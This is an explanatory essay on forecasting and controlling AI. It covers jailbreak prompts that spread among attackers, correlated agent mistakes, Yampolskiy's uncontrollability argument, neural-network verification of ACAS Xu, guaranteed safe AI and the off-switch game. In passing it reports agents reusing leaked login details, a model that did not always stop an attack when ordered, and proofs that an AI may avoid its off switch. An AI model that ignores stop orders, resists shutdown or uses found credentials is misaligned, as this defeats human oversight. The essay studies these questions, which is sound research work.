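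New tools let a model do things that it couldn't do in old conversations. If last year's model couldn't make payments, replaying last year's conversations won't show how often the new model pays the wrong person. A developer can add payments to the simulation, but then has to guess what people will ask for.

Users also adapt. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers keep drawing from the same pool of requests. Real attackers drop the requests that fail and share the ones that work. Suppose one request in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards every time, and all the others fail. A forecaster might correctly predict ten successes in the first million requests. But if someone posts the successful request online and 5,000 people copy it, there will be 5,000 more successes, even though the model hasn't changed.

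Models can influence one another in a similar way. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with one chance in 10,000 of making a certain mistake on a given day. If the agents work separately, the company can expect about one mistake a day, and more than five on only about one day in 1,700. If they share notes and all copy the first mistake, there will be no mistakes on 37% of days and 10,000 on the other 63%. Testing one agent at a time would give the same result in both cases. UK AISI saw a small version of this when a Mythos 5 agent left login details and instructions that later agents found and used.

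Developers can reduce these problems by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, which would show how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour before it happens. The forecast would then cover only the next few days or weeks instead of the model's whole life, and the users and tools will probably change little in that time.

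### Forecasting when an ability will arrive

A developer forecasting how a model will behave can run it, copy it and examine its internal calculations, because the model already exists. Forecasting when AI will be able to do something is different because it concerns systems that nobody has built. The timing depends on how much companies spend, what researchers invent and what governments allow, as well as on how models learn.

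A scaling law relates loss to computing power and contains no dates, so a forecaster can correctly predict what a model will be able to do and still be wrong about when. Suppose that some ability reliably appears with ten times today's computing power. If the power used for the largest models doubles every year, the ability will arrive in about 3.3 years. If that power quadruples every year, the ability will arrive in about 1.7 years. A more efficient training method could bring it sooner.

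New abilities can appear without a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. It also notes that experts disagree about how far AI will advance in specialised fields by 2028 to 2030, and when.

Knowing when a model will gain an ability can show when a forecast of its good conduct may go out of date, though not how the model will use that ability. This matters most for models like GPT-5.5, which held back in the invented scenarios mainly because of practical obstacles.

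## A collision-avoidance network with proved limits: control without exact prediction

Even the best forecasts of what a new model will do have a wide margin of error. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no method could let people "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of an AI smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

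His proof of unpredictability works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

This resembles Arbital's argument about Deep Blue. Here too, the third line follows only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least the hard ones. Even a child can predict that a superintelligence trying to answer correctly will say that 2 + 2 is 4.

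The third line also leaves out time. Suppose a mathematician needs a year to work out a decision the AI makes in a second. The mathematician can reach the same decision, but is hardly as smart as the AI, and the prediction comes too late to be useful.

Someone who runs a copy of the AI can predict its decisions without working them out. The person and the copy together may be as smart as the AI, which is consistent with the definition because it compares the AI with a person alone. The proof therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an unaided person cannot predict all of a much smarter AI's actions in time to use the predictions.

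Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. He thinks unpredictability limits how good these predictions can get, especially for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar field. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some computationally irreducible processes is predictable even though the details are not.

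### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

The argument from unpredictability to uncontrollability assumes that controlling a system requires predicting its exact actions, which is false. A haulage company can't predict how fast one of its lorries will be going at 3:15 tomorrow, but if it fits a device that cuts the engine's power at 90 km/h, it knows the lorry won't go faster than that on a level road. Prediction doesn't guarantee control either, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't stop it.

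An example from Yampolskiy shows that a system can be easy to predict and still be poorly controlled. A passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would do them good. Of the four, the car under explicit control is the easiest to predict and the most likely to cause a crash.

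Yampolskiy, by contrast, thinks no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who control an AI may give it dangerous orders, while an AI that decides for itself leaves people without control. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the AI.

He also says that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. A 1% chance of extinction would be far too high. But people then need to know how small they can make the risk, and they can't learn that from a proof that they cannot foresee every action.

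Yampolskiy grants that people can verify and fully control a simple fixed program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. When he wrote this, researchers had already proved limits on the behaviour of much more complicated systems, including neural networks that nobody could understand by reading their weights.

### Proving what a network will never advise

The ACAS Xu system advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its advice originally came from a two-gigabyte table. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks as a prototype replacement that needs less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove facts about these networks' advice.

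Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advice can be "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is three degrees per second. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft are too close in height.

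Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if they had seen no failures, they could only have concluded that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 500,000 for encounters like the simulated ones. A proof can cover every possible encounter of a given kind.

The researchers stated each property as a range of inputs and a claim about the network's output for those inputs. One property is that if an intruder is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, and both are moving at 960 feet per second or more, the network will never output "clear of conflict".

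There are infinitely many such encounters, because distance and speed vary continuously. But each of the networks' 300 internal nodes simply adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer, then passes on the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Once someone knows which nodes pass on 0, the rest is linear arithmetic, and a standard method can check a whole range of inputs at once.

A toy network with one input, x, shows how this works. One node computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is a + b. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 2, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 2.

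| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Limit on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | At most 3 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | At most 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | At most 2 |

The first row adds the highest values of a and b, which the two nodes can never reach together, so its limit of 3 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. When the range is split at 0, the output is at most 1 in one half and at most 2 in the other, so two short calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

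With 300 nodes, there can be up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote Reluplex, a program that searches for an input that violates the property and splits a node into two cases only after several attempts to make that node's numbers consistent. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. If Reluplex shows that no violation exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

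| Claim | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
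| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four claims about giving the right advice throughout a particular region | 1 each | All proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| In certain encounters far apart in height, "weak left" is followed by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

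The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real fault. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy, and the researchers said retraining would address it. A counterexample like this is useful because it gives engineers the exact input that causes the problem.

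The proofs limit what the networks can advise, but they don't show that the advice prevents collisions. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move one of them sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The aircraft could therefore crash even if the network satisfied the property. Katz and colleagues left to future work the task of verifying that following the advice avoids collisions.

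### How large a network people can verify

Verification tools are much better than they were in 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu checks, including the five that Reluplex had run out of time on. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, with a time limit of about two minutes per check.

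The largest network in that competition recognises images and has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The best tool settled all 18 claims about whether changing certain pixels could make the network misclassify an image, proving 17 and refuting one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the largest network was no bigger a year later. Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many parameters.

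Size is only part of the difficulty. The 2025 competition also included two image networks that used the transformer design, as language models do, and had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The best tool proved only 125 of 200 claims about them and left the rest undecided. The benchmark's organisers had removed the easiest claims, so this result understates what the tool can generally do, but the transformers were also very small.

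Computer memory is another limit. The leading tools compute bounds on each layer much as the table for the toy network does, but with tighter formulas. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that the standard software has to fit a network's parameters and much other data in the memory of a single graphics chip. They split the parameters between two chips, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on some networks without changing the results. More chips will help with memory, but the number of cases can still grow very rapidly. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

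Language models also accept far more varied inputs than the collision-avoidance network, which takes five numbers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata (2026)* notes that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run prompts and check the outputs would have to run them all to prove that none causes a given output. Checking many prompts at once requires some structure in the prompts or the model that the verifier can use.

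One way around this is to verify a small filter that sits in front of a large model. The competition includes two such filters, each with about 4,000 parameters. One identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other identifies medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools try to prove that the filter correctly classifies every point in a small region around a sentence and its rewordings. The best tool settled all 1,080 claims, proving 433 and refuting 647. The proofs cover only these numerical regions, and a user might think of another rewording that falls outside them.

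A verifier can also be wrong. One benchmark in the competition consists entirely of false claims with well-hidden counterexamples. In 2025, one tool reported proving 12 of these claims and another reported proving 18, which probably means they had bugs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. That would be useful now that AI helps to write verifiers. Two researchers spent two months building the 2026 runner-up with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

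### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, proposed a way to extend such guarantees from a network's outputs to their effects. A guaranteed safe AI would need three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
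- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

The proof might show that harm is impossible in the model, or only that its probability is below some limit.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam under a specification that the water must never rise above 20 metres. According to the world model, rivers raise the level by at most 0.3 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 0.5 metres an hour. A simple guard checks the level every hour. If the water is at 19.7 metres or below, the AI may set the gates however it likes until the next check. If the water is higher, the guard opens them fully.

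The proof has two steps. If the water is at or below 19.7 metres, an hour with the gates shut can raise it to at most 20 metres. If it is between 19.7 and 20 metres, the open gates lower it by at least 0.2 metres an hour, whatever the rivers do. So if the water starts at or below 20 metres, it never rises above that. The proof uses no facts about the AI's reasoning, so it holds even if the AI is far more intelligent than the engineers and they can't predict a single setting it will choose.

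But the guarantee also depends on the world model and the specification. If a landslide falls into the reservoir, the level could jump by a metre, which the world model treats as impossible. And if fully open gates would flood a village downstream, the guard will flood it and still meet the specification, because the specification doesn't mention the village.

Kaulen and colleagues describe networks that predict settings for a power grid, with a specification based on known limits on voltage and power flow. The best tool proved 58 of 69 claims about these networks and refuted 5. However, the benchmark's proposers say that the changes in demand it considers don't exactly match physical laws. The proofs are sound for the modeled changes, but a real grid may face different ones.

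Harm is much harder to specify for a general assistant. An email that reveals a surprise party and one that reveals the name of a whistle-blower may have the same form, but only the second could ruin someone's life. To tell them apart, a specification would need to cover secrets, employers, loyalty and much else. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know even an AI's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

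Andrew Dickson criticised the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that a strong guarantee against a threat such as an engineered disease would need models and measurements of biology that nobody has. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a world model, whose assumptions people can examine and improve.

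That is a fair defence of the proposal for dams and power grids, where engineers know the main dangers and can leave a margin for error. It is weaker for an assistant that can email anyone about anything, because the disagreement there is about whether anyone can write an adequate model at all. A specification for such an assistant could still rule out a few specific actions, such as transferring money.

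A proof about one AI also doesn't restrain any other AI. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even if developers built a provably safe AI, someone could remove its safeguards or build an equally capable one without any, and then distribute it widely. This is a strong objection to relying on verification alone, but stopping people from running unverified AI is mainly a task for governments and computer security.

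### The off-switch game

When nobody can write down in advance what would be harmful, an AI might instead leave the final decision to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied when an AI would have a reason to do this.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but isn't sure what that is. For example, it might be considering whether to clear out its owner's garage. There is a 60% chance that the owner would be pleased, which is worth +10. There is a 40% chance that the boxes contain treasured letters, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. The robot's options have these average values:

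- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to an owner who knows what is in the boxes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The same reasoning works for any numbers. If U is the action's value to the owner, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average

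E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly. The owner only has to judge the proposal to clear out the garage when the robot makes it, without having foreseen it.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot has to want what the owner wants and be uncertain about it. The owner has to know whether the action is good and decide accordingly. Asking must cost nothing, and the switch must work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves examined what happens if people make mistakes:

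| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an owner who is always right | Deferring to an owner who is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

At 60% confidence, the robot should defer even to an owner who makes mistakes. At 95%, it does better by acting at once, since it is right more often than the owner. At 100%, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge.

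Critics have focused on that confidence. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI will let people stop it only while it expects to learn more from them about what they want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey shows that a programming mistake could end this deference much sooner. If the developers wrongly ruled out the owner's real preferences from the start, the robot could become confident of something false and ignore an order to shut down when its owner most needed it to obey.

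The assumption that the person knows best is also doubtful when the AI is very capable. Suppose the owner can't tell what is in the boxes and would refuse permission, because clearing them out is worth −2 on average. The robot has looked inside and found only old newspapers, so it knows clearing them out is worth +10. If it can't show the owner what it found, deferring yields 0 and acting yields 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI in such a situation may do best by avoiding the off switch, even when it wants exactly what the person wants and the person is perfectly rational. Michael Redmond's reaction to move 37 suggests that such situations could be common, because if AlphaGo had needed an expert's approval for each move, he could not have said whether to allow that one.

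It is also unclear how developers would give a real AI the robot's motives. Russell, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, is optimistic that AI could learn what people value from the huge written and filmed record of human behaviour. He adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to get this right, since one household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner could put the industry out of business.

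Today's language models were not built to play the off-switch game, so the theorem doesn't show that they will accept being stopped. Mythos 5, for example, usually but not always abandoned its attack when its summary contained an order to stop. A switch that cuts a computer's power doesn't depend on the AI's motives, but somebody has to notice the problem and reach the switch before the harm is done. The switch also stops only the programs running on that computer.
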